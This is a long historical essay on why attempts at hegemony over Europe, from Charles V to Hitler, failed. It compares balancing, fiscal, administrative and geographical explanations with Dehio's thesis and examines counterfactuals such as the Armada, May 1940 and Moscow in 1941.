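Schweller put more weight on greed. He argued that earlier writers had treated bandwagoning as a kind of surrender, but that many states join the stronger side for gain and may do so without feeling threatened. Bavaria, for example, signed an alliance with France in August 1805, before Napoleon had beaten the Austrians, and gained the Tyrol and a royal title. After allying with Napoleon in 1807, Russia took Finland from Sweden with his encouragement.

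The French disagreed about whether conquest would attract allies or enemies. In 1794, according to Schweller, Napoleon said that once France had overwhelmed Germany, Spain and Italy would "fall of themselves". Lazare Carnot, who organised the revolutionary armies, warned after that year's victories that annexing too much would prepare "an interminable war". Carnot better predicted how the great powers would react, though Napoleon's prediction was fairly accurate for the smaller states near France. Their behaviour is consistent with balancing theory, since even its supporters expect a weak state next to a strong one to give in. Stephen Walt, one of the best-known supporters, held that states respond to threats more than to power alone, and that a threat depends on a state's total strength, its distance, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions.

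Whiteneck replied that the larger states submitted to France only under pressure. His table lists ten departures from British-led coalitions between 1793 and 1807. Seven followed defeat, invasion or occupation, and an eighth followed a threat of invasion. Of the other two, one resulted from a dispute over Poland and the other from Tsar Paul's erratic conduct.

Whiteneck also argued that British leadership changed what a threatened state could sensibly do. He modeled this as two games between France and a continental power such as Austria. The numbers below rank the continental power's preferences, with 4 as the best outcome.

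| | France offers a reward | France threatens punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain not actively leading** | | |
| Stay out of the coalition | 3 | 2 |
| Join the coalition | 4 | 1 |
| **Britain actively leading** | | |
| Stay out of the coalition | 3 | 1 |
| Join the coalition | 2 | 4 |

In his rankings, France always does better by threatening, so only the right-hand column matters. The continental power prefers to stay out without Britain (2 against 1), but it prefers to join if Britain supplies money, ships and troops (4 against 1).

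The games clarify Whiteneck's argument but do not test it, because he chose the rankings himself. Prussia is the main difficulty for the argument. It made peace in 1795 without having suffered anything like its later defeat at Jena, and stayed neutral for eleven years. It refused to join the coalition in 1799 even though Britain was paying allies and landing troops in Holland. Whiteneck also says Prussia declared war alongside Austria in 1809, but it stayed out. His account works well for Austria, which went back to war with France after each defeat, and for Russia in 1807.

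### Neighbours, islands and Dehio

Frendem's thesis explains Prussia's caution better. He argued that a continental power faces danger from both a possible hegemon and its own neighbours. Resisting the hegemon uses up troops that the state may need against a neighbour, and the neighbour may ally with the hegemon. Joining the hegemon protects the state from the neighbour but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem expected states to choose the less dangerous course, or to mix the two if both were dangerous. In 1795 Prussia's natural partners against France were Austria and Russia, its rivals for the last pieces of Poland.

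Britain had no land border with Austria or Prussia to defend, so it could put its money and ships into resisting France. Frendem argued that offshore states can often protect themselves by using promises of support or threats of enmity to keep the continental powers divided, and need to do more only when that fails. Levy and Thompson add that Britain could become supreme at sea without uniting the continent against it. Their safety also allowed offshore powers to wait before intervening, as the United States did until 1917.

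Threatened states usually resisted, but their coalitions were often incomplete and broke up after defeats. This makes Dehio's argument stronger than it would be if balancing were automatic, because a power that the strongest army could not reach gave the others an ally to rejoin. But unreliable coalitions on the continent do not prove that only outside powers could have stopped the strongest land power, as France's long resistance to Charles V shows.

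The evidence about sea powers also covers only half of Dehio's case, because Russia was a land power with neighbours who feared it. After 1815 it had the largest army in Europe. In 1853 it occupied the Ottoman territories on the Danube. Britain and France went to war with it the following year, and Austria massed its army on the frontier to force the Russians out, even though Russian troops had helped save Austria from revolution in 1849.

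## Did the bids fail through weak finance, weak administration or difficult geography?

Austria stayed out of the fighting in the Crimean War, but keeping an army on the frontier cost so much that in 1855 its government sold many of its state railways to a company backed by French bankers. The states that sought hegemony over Europe spent far more. Several scholars attribute their failure to weak finances and administration, and others to Europe's geography. A weakness can explain a defeat only if the winners suffered less from it, so testing these explanations requires comparing both sides.

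### Mercenaries, loans and sold offices

Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares early modern Europe with ancient China, where the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. Hui argues that a balance of power is only one possible result of competition between states, and that a strong state can overcome it by dividing its enemies, by deceit and brutality, and above all by "self-strengthening reforms" that let it draw directly on its own population. For most of the early modern period, European rulers instead chose what she calls "self-weakening expedients".

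| Need | Reform | Expedient | Later cost of the expedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscription | Mercenaries raised by private contractors | High wages; unpaid troops mutinied |
| Money | Taxes collected by the state | Private tax collectors and loans | Lenders took over future revenue |
| Officials | Appointment on merit | Sale of offices | Officials kept part of the taxes, and the crown had to buy back their posts to remove them |

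France might have come to rely on a standing army and taxes instead of mercenaries and the sale of offices. In 1445, near the end of the Hundred Years' War, Charles VII created a standing cavalry and raised taxes sharply. But he still hired foreign infantry and sold offices, and his successors relied on such methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. The Habsburgs did the same to compete. Hui calls the result a balance of relative weaknesses. In 1557 both the Spanish and the French crowns stopped paying their bankers, and two years later they made peace.

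Her argument explains why neither side could decisively defeat the other. It explains less well why the Habsburgs were the ones who failed, because France had the same problems.

Louis XIV does not fit this explanation easily either. His government still sold offices, but it raised enormous armies. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, estimated that in 1695 France had 400,000 soldiers out of 20 million people and England 100,000 out of 5 million, or about 2 per cent of the population in each case. Louis had more trouble paying his soldiers than finding them. The winter of 1708–09, which killed thousands of Charles XII's Swedes, also ruined the French harvest, and in 1709 Louis offered to give up most of what he had gained. The allies then demanded that he help drive his own grandson out of Spain. He refused, and France fought on for several more years.

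### Why Napoleon did not repeat the Qin conquest

The Revolution abolished sold offices and private tax collection, introduced conscription and opened senior posts to talent. Hui thinks that by 1810 France was on the verge of doing to Europe what Qin had done to China. She gives six reasons why it failed:

- France had to invent most of its new methods within a few years, while Qin could borrow from centuries of practice.
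- The French reforms were so new that they alarmed every other government.
- The conquered states had weak administrations, which made them harder to absorb.
- Napoleon depended on allies for men and supplies. They provided half of the 600,000 troops he gathered against Russia.
- He might need a beaten enemy as his next ally, so he could not destroy its army for good. Spanish soldiers went home and became guerrillas, and Austria and Prussia rebuilt their forces.
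- Britain could use its wealth and credit to draw his allies away.

Dependence on allies is the best supported of these explanations. Bavaria changed sides in October 1813, and ten days later Saxon troops went over to the enemy during the battle of Leipzig. But German contingents had served Napoleon well enough while he was winning, and they left after he had lost his main army in Russia. His dependence on them turned the defeat in Russia into a collapse, but it did not cause that defeat.

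Her point about alarm is weaker, since the four other great powers did not all fight France at the same time until 1813. She also says that France inherited crippling debts from the old monarchy, but after France defaulted in 1797, its bad reputation with lenders was the bigger problem.

Hitler's war tests the claim that Napoleon was not ruthless enough to succeed. German brutality in the Soviet Union stiffened resistance there. Hui accepts that the Axis powers used brutal methods but says stronger opposition offset them. Brutality probably worked better for Qin because its victims seldom helped one another.

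### How bad were the Habsburg debts?

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives the best-known account of overstretch, in which a state's commitments outgrow its ability to pay for them. The Habsburgs had American silver, rich provinces and excellent infantry, but Kennedy argues that they could not afford about 140 years of war on many fronts and did too little to protect the economies that paid for it.

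The Netherlands cost Spain the most, and some Spaniards wanted to leave. Kennedy found the reasons for staying somewhat plausible. If Spain withdrew, France or the Dutch would take its place, and Spanish ministers valued their king's reputation above almost everything. Philip IV and his advisers also believed that war in the Netherlands kept their enemies busy far from Spain. A government could therefore see that its commitments were too expensive and still think none of them safe to drop.

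By older estimates, the Spanish crown owed perhaps 20 million ducats when Philip II took over in 1556 and as much as 100 million when he died in 1598, by which time interest may have taken two-thirds of its revenue. Philip suspended payments to his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596.

Drelichman and Voth, in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (2010), used new archival evidence to reconstruct Castile's accounts for 1566–96 and reached a much milder verdict. Revenue had grown too, so the ratio of debt to revenue stayed roughly the same. Castile also had large and rising primary surpluses, meaning that revenue exceeded all spending other than interest. A debt stays constant relative to the economy when

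primary surplus = debt × (interest rate − growth rate of the economy)

with the surplus and the debt both measured as shares of national income. In Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits*, the two economists put Philip's debts at 60 per cent of GDP. At an interest rate of 7 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, to take round numbers, he would have needed a surplus of 3 per cent of GDP. Relative to national income, Britain's debt after the Napoleonic wars was more than four times as large as Philip's.

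On this evidence, the defaults came from temporary shortages of cash. Philip stopped paying short-term loans, renegotiated them and borrowed again from many of the same bankers, whose profits in normal years more than covered their losses. In a 2007 version of the work on sustainability, however, Drelichman and Voth found that Spain's finances deteriorated permanently after the defeat of the Armada in 1588. Even if they are right, the lasting damage came after the defeat, so it cannot have been the cause.

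Ferguson (2025) proposed in *Ferguson's Law* that any great power that spends more on interest than on defence risks losing its rank. Spain in 1598 would fit if the older figures are correct. Britain is an exception, because for decades after 1815 it spent more on interest than on its army and navy and remained a great power. The burden did less harm because Britain was at peace with the other great powers for most of that time and its creditors trusted it.

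Philip could probably have afforded his debts over twenty years, but a cash shortage could still wreck a campaign. After the default of 1575, he could not pay his army in the Netherlands. Thousands of soldiers mutinied, and in November 1576 they sacked Antwerp, the richest city in the region, and killed several thousand people. Catholic and Protestant provinces had already been negotiating, and within days they agreed to drive the Spanish troops out together.

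### Empires joined by inheritance

The agreement of 1576 was unusual because people in different Habsburg provinces rarely rebelled together. *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe* (Nexon, 2009) explains this by describing the Habsburg lands as composite states. Each province had its own laws, taxes and privileges, and often shared little with the others except a ruler. That made central control difficult, but it also made revolts easier to contain. When Ghent refused to pay a war tax in 1539, it got little help from elsewhere, and Charles V marched in and took away its privileges. Rulers could also set classes against each other, for example by exempting nobles from a tax that townspeople had to pay.

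Nexon argued that the Reformation weakened these barriers. Protestant beliefs connected nobles, merchants and artisans in different provinces and gave them friends abroad. Disputes over taxes and local rights became harder to settle once people thought their salvation was at stake. Rulers also found it harder to present themselves differently to each group of subjects.

Charles understood the danger. In June 1546 he told his sister Mary of Hungary that he would justify war on Hesse and Saxony by their treatment of the Duke of Brunswick. He wrote that this pretext would not hide the religious motive for long, but would divide the Protestants in the meantime. It did, and some Protestant princes fought on his side or stayed neutral when he won at Mühlberg the next year. The religious settlement he imposed on Germany in 1548 reunited his opponents and led to the revolt of 1552.

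Philip II sent the Duke of Alba to the Netherlands with an army in 1567, after Protestant crowds had smashed images in hundreds of churches. Alba's courts executed about a thousand people, and he demanded a permanent 10 per cent tax on sales. By 1572 the revolt combined grievances over religion, taxation and provincial rights, and exiles returned by sea to lead it. But religion also divided the rebels, and in 1579 several Catholic provinces in the south, alarmed by militant Calvinists, made peace with Spain.

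Nexon doubts that the Habsburgs overextended themselves because of a general law about great powers. He thinks the politics of managing so many separate territories caused it, and that religious conflict made it worse. This improves on Kennedy's account because it explains why the Habsburgs could not simply raise more money from their richer provinces. But composite states could also break up when religion played little part. Catalonia and Portugal both revolted in 1640, mainly over Spain's demands for soldiers and money, and Portugal never returned to Habsburg rule.

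The argument explains little about later bids. Protestants in the Cévennes mountains rose against Louis XIV in 1702, and he had to send a marshal and thousands of troops, but the revolt stayed local. Napoleon and Hitler conquered their empires within a few years, and the resistance they met came from people they had just defeated.

### Revolt against occupation

Spain has the strongest claim to have worn down a conqueror by popular resistance. In 1810 Napoleon had more than 300,000 troops there, but Marshal Masséna could take only about 65,000 of them into Portugal to attack the British commander Wellington. Most of the rest were besieging cities, holding towns, escorting convoys or chasing guerrillas. Wellington's British and Portuguese army, roughly as large as Masséna's, stopped him at the fortified lines outside Lisbon.

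The guerrillas and Wellington needed each other, because guerrilla bands could not take fortified cities and Wellington could not have faced 300,000 French troops. If the French spread out to control the countryside, Wellington could advance against the troops left in front of him, but if they concentrated against him, they lost the countryside. The revolt therefore made British intervention far more effective, as Dehio's theory would suggest, but did not replace it.

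German rule after 1940 was harsher, and for several years resistance to it was much less effective. Germany also profited from the occupation. France at first paid 20 million Reichsmarks a day in occupation costs, and by autumn 1944 nearly eight million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. People in the occupied countries hid fugitives, gathered intelligence and sabotaged railways, but they usually could not expel a German garrison.

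Two risings in August 1944 show how much resistance movements depended on outside armies. The Polish Home Army fought in Warsaw for 63 days while Soviet forces stood across the Vistula. The Germans crushed the rising and then demolished most of what remained of the city. Resistance fighters in Paris rose on 19 August, and French and American troops reached them within a week. Yugoslavia was the closest to an exception. Communist partisans controlled large areas there by themselves, but Soviet troops helped them take Belgrade that October.

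### Did mountains and scattered farmland keep Europe divided?

Geographical explanations start much earlier. In the best known, from 1997, Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and indented coastlines kept Europe divided, while China had fewer such barriers. The historian Walter Scheidel combined geography with politics in *Escape from Rome* (2019). According to Koyama's review, Scheidel argued that western Europe lost the Roman tax system and that power then split among kings, nobles, cities and the Church. China faced dangerous nomads on one side, which encouraged its people to pool their resources under one ruler. Most of western Europe was too far from the steppe for this to happen. Scheidel wrote in Rorotoko that after Rome, Europe "never again came close to being ruled by a single empire".

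An obvious objection to the geographical explanation is that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with some 6 per cent of Europe. Hui similarly objected that Qin conquered an area whose mountain ranges and great rivers, including the Yellow River and the Yangtze, had helped independent states to form.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) used a computer model to test whether the position of the barriers mattered more than their number. The model divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to edge, and started in 1000 BC with every hexagon independent. In each five-year step, conflict could break out between neighbouring hexagons, most often where the land was productive. If different states held them, the states fought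 a war and the winner took the loser's hexagon. Border areas could also break away. Each of the 30 runs lasted 500 steps, to AD 1500.

A state's chance of winning depended on its farmland and on the terrain:

chance that A beats B = A's productivity ÷ [(A's productivity + B's productivity) × (1 + obstacle)]

In the model, the obstacle is set at zero for flat, temperate land and at 2 for land more rugged than 90% of the rest. When two equal states fight on land that rugged, each wins one war in six, and the remaining two-thirds of wars change nothing.

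| Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Full model | China unites; Europe stays divided among several medium-sized states |
| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Europe unites too, but a few centuries after China |
| Equally productive land everywhere | Almost the same as the full model |
| No obstacles and equally productive land | Europe and China unite at about the same pace |

The economists measured unity by squaring each state's share of the territory and adding the squares. A single state scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. China came close to 1 by the end, while Europe stayed at about 0.2. The difference came from where the mountains and good land lay. Northern China has one large, fertile plain, and the state that held it could usually overpower the rest. Europe's productive areas are scattered, and mountains cut off Spain and Italy.

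This answers much of Hui's objection. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also note that Qin's rivals attempted similar reforms, so the reforms explain less of Qin's victory. But the model contains no rulers who make choices, so it cannot show that Qin would have won without its reforms.

The model has more serious limits as an explanation of the bids themselves. It stops in 1500, before Charles V was elected emperor, and it leaves out alliances, though the economists expect that these would have kept Europe even more divided. Their definition of Europe ends at a line from St Petersburg to Trieste, which excludes most of Russia. They also measure annexation, whereas a hegemon could control its neighbours' foreign policy without annexing them. A reviewer in Reason makes this distinction, agreeing with Scheidel that neither Habsburg Spain nor Bourbon France could have unified Europe but calling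 him much too dismissive of their chances of becoming hegemonic.

Mountains did little to stop the later conquerors. Napoleon crossed the Alps to win northern Italy in 1800, and his armies entered Vienna, Berlin and Madrid. Germany conquered Norway in two months in the spring of 1940, and a year later it overran mainland Greece in less than a month. The Channel and the distances of Russia did stop them, but both are part of Dehio's own argument. Europe's internal geography helps explain why a would-be hegemon had several strong neighbours to defeat, but not why Napoleon and Hitler lost after defeating them.

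### Enemies on several sides

The strongest continental state usually had those neighbours all around it. In the model, a state fighting several wars at once divides its strength among them. By the same formula, a state with a productivity of 3 has a three-in-four chance of beating a neighbour with a productivity of 1 on flat ground. If it fights three such neighbours at once, it can send only 1 against each, so its chance of winning each war falls to one in two, and its chance of winning all three is one in eight.

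Philip II weakened one front to reinforce another in 1590, when he ordered the Duke of Parma to take his army from the Netherlands into France to save Paris from the Protestant Henry of Navarre. Parma succeeded, but the Dutch commander, Maurice of Nassau, took advantage of Parma's absence and the army's weakness to recover Zutphen, Deventer and Nijmegen the following year. Germany's forces were also divided in June 1944, with nearly 60 divisions in France and the Low Countries and more than 20 in Italy while most of the army was fighting in the east. Germany also kept over 300,000 men in Norway, partly because Hitler expected a British landing there.

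But a state in a central position can move troops between fronts faster than its enemies can, and it may beat them separately. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 before Prussia joined the war, then Prussia in 1806 before the main Russian army arrived. In 1914 Germany planned to beat France in about six weeks and then send its troops east by rail.

These plans required at least one enemy to leave the war and stay out of it. France before 1812 could force Austria and Prussia to make peace, but not Britain. Germany forced Russia out of the war in 1918, but by then American soldiers were arriving in France. A central position was most dangerous when even the strongest army could not reach one of the surrounding powers. Dehio made nearly the same argument.

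### Which explanations compete with Dehio's?

An explanation based on finance, administration or geography competes with Dehio's if it implies that the bid would probably have failed even without help from outside Europe to the bidder's enemies. If it shows why that help was so effective, both explanations can be right. Which case applies depends largely on whether those enemies had the same weaknesses.

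| Bid | Bidder's main weaknesses | Did its enemies share them? |
|---|---|---|
| Charles V | Loans, mercenaries, separate provinces, religious division | France shared the first two |
| Philip II | Cash shortages, mutinies, the Dutch revolt | France was worse off during its civil wars; the Dutch came to pay their troops more reliably |
| Louis XIV | Expensive credit, sold offices, famine | Austria was also short of money; Britain and the Dutch borrowed cheaply |
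| Napoleon | Poor credit, unreliable allies, revolt in Spain | Austria, Prussia and Russia were short of money; Britain was not |
| Germany, 1914–18 | Food shortages, weak allies, several fronts | Russia collapsed first; Britain and France could import food |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Too little oil, several fronts, hostile subjects | The Soviet Union lost much of its food and coal; the United States had plenty of both, and of oil |

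Internal weakness challenges Dehio's argument most seriously in the two Habsburg cases. Charles V faced rebellious princes in Germany and a France as indebted as he was, and these might have stopped him without the Ottomans. The Dutch had already been fighting Philip II for thirteen years when Elizabeth I sent them an army in 1585. Nexon's account of provinces that shared only a ruler explains both failures better than Dehio's outside reserve does.

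From Louis XIV onwards, the enemies that avoided the bidders' problems were mainly sea powers with access to overseas trade. Poor credit hurt France because Britain had good credit. The British navy helped cause Germany's food shortage in 1916–17. In these cases, the bidders' weaknesses fit within Dehio's explanation.

Weak administration does not explain the failure of either German bid very well. The German high command demanded an armistice at the end of September 1918, about a month before sailors mutinied at Kiel and revolution spread through the cities, so the army was losing before the state broke down. Germany had no revolution in the Second World War. Its arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, and the government could still find men to defend Berlin when Soviet troops were a few streets from Hitler's bunker.

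## How close did any bid come to success?

By late April 1945, no decision in Berlin could have saved the German bid, but in May 1940 the British war cabinet had spent three days discussing whether to seek peace terms. If a few such decisions could easily have gone the other way, luck explains part of the record and Dehio's outside reserve explains less of it. Simms (2013) wrote in *Europe* that the defeats of Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler were neither inevitable nor random.

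### How historians judge counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a reasoned claim about what would have happened had one event gone differently. Claims about causes usually imply a counterfactual, so historians have difficulty avoiding such speculation, although some, including A. J. P. Taylor and E. H. Carr, thought they should. Goertz and Levy point out in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005) that calling one event necessary for another means that the second would not have happened without the first. Crediting the British navy with stopping Napoleon likewise implies a claim about what would have happened without the navy.

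*Unmaking the West* (2006), edited by Philip Tetlock, Richard Ned Lebow and Geoffrey Parker, collects essays on how easily European history might have gone differently. In the book's approach, the imagined change should be small and plausible, such as a missed message or a close vote, because a large change alters too much else. The historian then has to trace each step from the change to the supposed result, and finally ask whether other forces would have brought about much the same outcome later.

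The outbreak of the First World War shows how hard the last question can be to answer. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of his assassin in Sarajevo because the procession had taken a wrong turn, so a small change would have saved him. Lebow argued that if war had not come in 1914, Germany would within three years have become too weak for a two-front war, making war less likely. According to Goertz and Levy, Levy replied that German leaders expected this and would have found another pretext for war before it happened.

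### The Armada, 1588

Philip II planned for the Armada to escort the Duke of Parma's army from Flanders to Kent. The fleet anchored off Calais on 6 August, about 40 km from Dunkirk, one of the two ports where Parma's men were to board their ships. They needed 48 hours to board. But a message that the fleet's commander, the Duke of Medina Sidonia, had sent on 31 July reached Parma only that morning, and the next arrived on the evening of 7 August. The English then attacked with fireships and scattered the fleet.

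Parker, in *Why the Armada failed*, wrote that the Spanish came within a few hours of success, and that the English could hardly have kept them from London once they had secured a beachhead. No English town had modern fortifications, according to Book and Sword's *What if the Armada Had Landed?*

A faster messenger, though a small and plausible change, would not have been enough to get Parma's army across the Channel. Parma had warned Philip that four warships could sink all the army's boats, and Dutch warships were blockading its ports. The Armada had to defeat the English and Dutch fleets first, and Parker's own evidence suggests that it could not. English gun carriages let crews reload during a battle, while most Spanish crews could do little more than fire the shot already in their heavy guns. On 8 August the English ship *Vanguard* fired 500 rounds, while the *Trinidad de Escala*, a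 Spanish ship with 22 guns, fired 38.

A landing might also have met more resistance than Parker expected. In *If the Armada Had Landed*, Younger (2008) found that England's land defences were better organised and more willing than historians had recognised. Parker and his co-author Colin Martin thought Spain could have conquered England but would soon have lost it under Philip's less capable son.

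Philip did not need to keep England, however. He was prepared to settle for toleration of English Catholics and the surrender of the Dutch towns that English troops held. Without English help, and with France in civil war, the Dutch might have given in. This is the strongest argument that the Armada could have changed the outcome, but hegemony still required a victory at sea, a successful landing, an English settlement, a Dutch surrender and a compliant France. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent.

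### Napoleon between Tilsit and Moscow

Napoleon dominated most of the continent after 1807, so his success depended on keeping what he had. The most obvious way to do that was not to invade Russia. He could have tolerated neutral ships in Russian ports, since he was himself selling licences to trade with Britain. Austria had no wish to fight him alone again, and he had married its emperor's daughter in 1810.

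Napoleon could also have let Russia attack first. Early in 1811 Tsar Alexander considered advancing into Poland and asked his friend Prince Adam Czartoryski whether the Poles would support him. The reply was discouraging, and Alexander dropped the idea. If Alexander had attacked, Napoleon could have fought him close to French depots, without the long march that destroyed the army of 1812.

The case against Napoleon's chances is that peace with Russia would not have ended his other wars. Britain and the Spaniards were still fighting him. Austria and Prussia had lost too much to accept the settlement willingly, and enforcing the Continental System kept causing new quarrels.

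The empire also depended heavily on Napoleon himself. In October 1812 General Claude-François de Malet escaped from detention in Paris, announced that Napoleon had died in Russia, and persuaded troops to arrest the minister of police. The plot collapsed within hours, but hardly any of the officials who believed him thought of proclaiming Napoleon's infant son emperor. If Napoleon had stayed in power until his death in 1821, his heir would have been ten years old. French hegemony could plausibly have lasted until then, which is more than any other bidder achieved, but it is much less likely to have survived him.

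### Germany in 1914 and spring 1918

In late August 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, took two army corps from the advance on Paris and sent them to East Prussia. They arrived after the Germans had won at Tannenberg, and they missed the battle of the Marne in September, when French and British troops pushed into a gap between two German armies. The two corps might have helped close that gap.

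A German victory on the Marne might not have ended the war. The German infantry had marched for weeks and was well ahead of its railways, while the French were bringing men from Lorraine by train. The French government had already left for Bordeaux and intended to fight on.

According to a profile that Goertz and Levy quote, the historian Niall Ferguson argued that Britain should have stayed neutral and let Germany win a limited war against France and Russia. He thought Germany would have respected its western neighbours' territory and settled for a European federation under its own leadership. Such a federation would probably have left France unable to decide on war and peace for itself. Ferguson's argument therefore implies that British intervention prevented German hegemony, though he thought that hegemony would have been mild.

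British neutrality was a real possibility at the beginning of August 1914, when the Liberal cabinet was badly divided. But Conservative leaders had offered to support helping France and Russia. If the cabinet had broken up, a coalition of Conservatives and pro-war Liberals might have taken Britain into the war within days, particularly after the Germans entered Belgium.

The German offensive of March 1918 nearly reached Amiens, a railway junction that the British army needed to move supplies between its northern and southern sectors. At one point German troops held Villers-Bretonneux, about 16 km from Amiens. The military historian David Zabecki argues that Germany's best chance was to take Amiens and Hazebrouck, the other main junction, but General Erich Ludendorff never consistently aimed for them.

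Capturing both towns might have forced the British back towards the Channel ports and separated them from the French. It would not necessarily have made either government surrender, and Germany had little time to exploit a success before the Americans arrived in large numbers. Gay (2026), in *Choosing Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 1916-1917*, writes that the offensive also used up Germany's best troops. Taking Amiens would have improved Germany's position in negotiations, but probably would not have let it dictate terms.

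### Britain in May 1940

The British war cabinet held nine tense meetings between 26 and 28 May 1940 on whether to fight on alone, by the biographer Roy Jenkins's count (quoted in McMenamin 2016), although Churchill wrote in his memoirs that the question never appeared on its agenda. On 25 May the chiefs of staff had presented a paper on Britain's prospects if France fell. They concluded that Britain faced defeat without the "full economic and financial support" of the United States, according to Military History Now's *Never Surrender* (2020).

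The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out through Mussolini what terms were available. HistoryNet notes that he had been the first choice to succeed Neville Chamberlain as prime minister earlier that month but had declined. It also notes that only 17,000 British troops had left Dunkirk by 28 May, so the cabinet could not know that most of the army would escape. Halifax accepting the premiership is perhaps the smallest change in any of these cases that could have had such large effects.

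*Why It Happened the Way It Did*, The Nation's review of Ian Kershaw's *Fateful Choices* (2007), describes what might have followed a peace between Britain and Germany. Hitler would have demanded Churchill's removal, and David Lloyd George, prime minister during the previous war, might have led a more compliant government. American aid would have stopped. Hitler could then have chosen when to attack the Soviet Union without keeping forces in the west against Britain. In *Hinge of Fate*, Schwarz (2000) found that historians broadly agree that a negotiated peace would probably have changed the war's outcome, though they dispute exactly what divided the cabinet.

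But peace talks might not have produced a settlement. Halifax said he would reject terms that threatened British independence, and Mussolini rebuffed a French approach a few days later. Churchill feared that even asking for terms would make it harder to resume the fight, which is plausible but impossible to test. The successful evacuation from Dunkirk might also have strengthened opposition to a settlement.

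The Nation goes further, claiming that Germany's chances of defeating the Soviet Union were never very great, even with Britain out of the war. This is too confident, because Germany had about 38 divisions in western Europe in June 1941 and could have used many of them in the east. The Soviet Union would also have lacked British tanks and American supplies. It might still have survived. But without Britain as a base, American and British armies could hardly have landed in France, so Hitler's defeat might have left the Soviet Union the strongest power from Poland to the Atlantic.

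### Moscow in autumn 1941

In February 1945 Hitler blamed his failure in Russia on Mussolini's invasion of Greece, because the Germans had gone to Italy's rescue and started the Russian campaign about four weeks late. Kershaw rejected this excuse, since wet weather would have delayed the attack anyway. *Blame it on Mussolini*, another review of Kershaw's book, published in the London Review of Books, finds the excuse more persuasive. It argues that snow and ice eventually stopped the Germans, and that an army four weeks ahead would have reached Moscow before the snow and ice came.

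The review also questions the common Russian view that losing Moscow would have mattered no more than it had in 1812. In 1941 Moscow was the centre of Soviet government, communications and railways. Stalin had a train ready to take him out of the city. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later said that if Stalin had left, Moscow would have burned, the Soviet Union would have collapsed and the coalition against Hitler would have broken up.

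Molotov's opinion deserves some weight because he was there, but he was also defending the importance of a leader he had served for decades. Much of the government had already moved to Kuibyshev, about 800 km to the east, and many factories had gone further. Worn-out German troops would have had to take or surround a city of several million people. The value of an extra four weeks is also doubtful. October mud held up the German advance before the hard frost, and an attack in May would have begun with rivers in flood and soft ground near the frontier.

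In a review reproduced by Picciano in *New Book*, Benjamin Carter Hett asks what would have happened if Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had not reported accurately on Japanese plans. Relying on this information, Stalin moved 20 divisions from the east to Moscow. Without them, the counter-attack of 5 December would have been weaker, though the Red Army had also raised many new divisions in the west. The Germans might then have held their positions or even entered the city, but forcing the Soviet government to make peace would have been more difficult.

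### Germany's choices about America

In both world wars, Germany took the step that turned American help for its enemies into full American participation. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, made the case for the first of these decisions in a memorandum of December 1916, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*. He wanted submarines to sink ships bound for Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Britain depended on imported food and grain was scarce, so he expected it to seek peace before American help could arrive. His calculation covered five months and about 10.75 million tons of shipping that supplied Britain:

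- Ships sunk: 600,000 tons × 5 months = 3 million tons.
- Neutral ships frightened away: two-fifths of 3 million tons = 1.2 million tons.
- Total loss: 4.2 million ÷ 10.75 million = 39 per cent.

For several months the submarines met or exceeded the target. In April 1917 the American admiral William Sims heard at the British Admiralty that the Germans were winning, as *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* recounts. Holtzendorff wrongly assumed that Britain could not adapt. The British rationed food, gave up less important imports and put ships into convoys. He was right that American troops would come slowly, but American money came almost at once.

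The campaign was partly a response to the help Americans were already giving Britain and France. Gay notes that the United States let its goods flow to both countries without seriously challenging the British blockade of Germany. German leaders considered that blockade illegal and saw little reason to spare the ships carrying those goods.

But they chose a very bad time to act. When the Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January 1917, the Federal Reserve Board's warning had just made it harder for the Allies to borrow. Revolution broke out in Russia two months later, and mutinies spread through the French army that spring. Germany's leaders could not have known all this, but the vice-chancellor, Karl Helfferich, had opposed the campaign. The Kaiser needed only to listen to his civilian ministers to delay it until the summer, and Germany might then have faced exhausted opponents with no American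 troops on the way.

This seems a better chance than the Marne or Amiens. But it would probably have led to a negotiated peace that left Germany dominant in eastern Europe, not immediate hegemony over the whole continent. Hunger at home and pressure from the generals would also have kept submarine warfare under consideration.

By December 1941 the United States had moved much closer to war. Its troops had gone to Iceland in July, and its warships had been escorting convoys since September. But Nagorski points out in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation* that Roosevelt deliberately left out Germany when he asked Congress for war against Japan on 8 December. Hitler declared war on the United States three days later.

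Historians have offered several explanations, which Schmider, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, reviews:

| Historian | Why Hitler declared war |
|---|---|
| Andreas Hillgruber, 1965 | To hide the fact that he had lost the initiative |
| Gerhard Weinberg, 1980 and 1995 | To bring in Japan, whose large navy Germany could not match; he also underestimated the United States |
| Eberhard Jäckel, 1981 | To make the Americans divide their forces between two oceans |
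| Ian Kershaw, 2007 | War was already coming in the Atlantic, and Japan needed support |

*Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), by Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman, also found strategic reasoning behind the decision. In Hett's account of the book, Hitler was sure that America would fight him eventually, and he hoped that Japan would distract it while he seized Soviet food and oil. In a passage that Langworth quotes in *Fateful Choices, by Ian Kershaw*, Kershaw called the gamble an attempt to recover the initiative that was "doomed from the very outset to failure".

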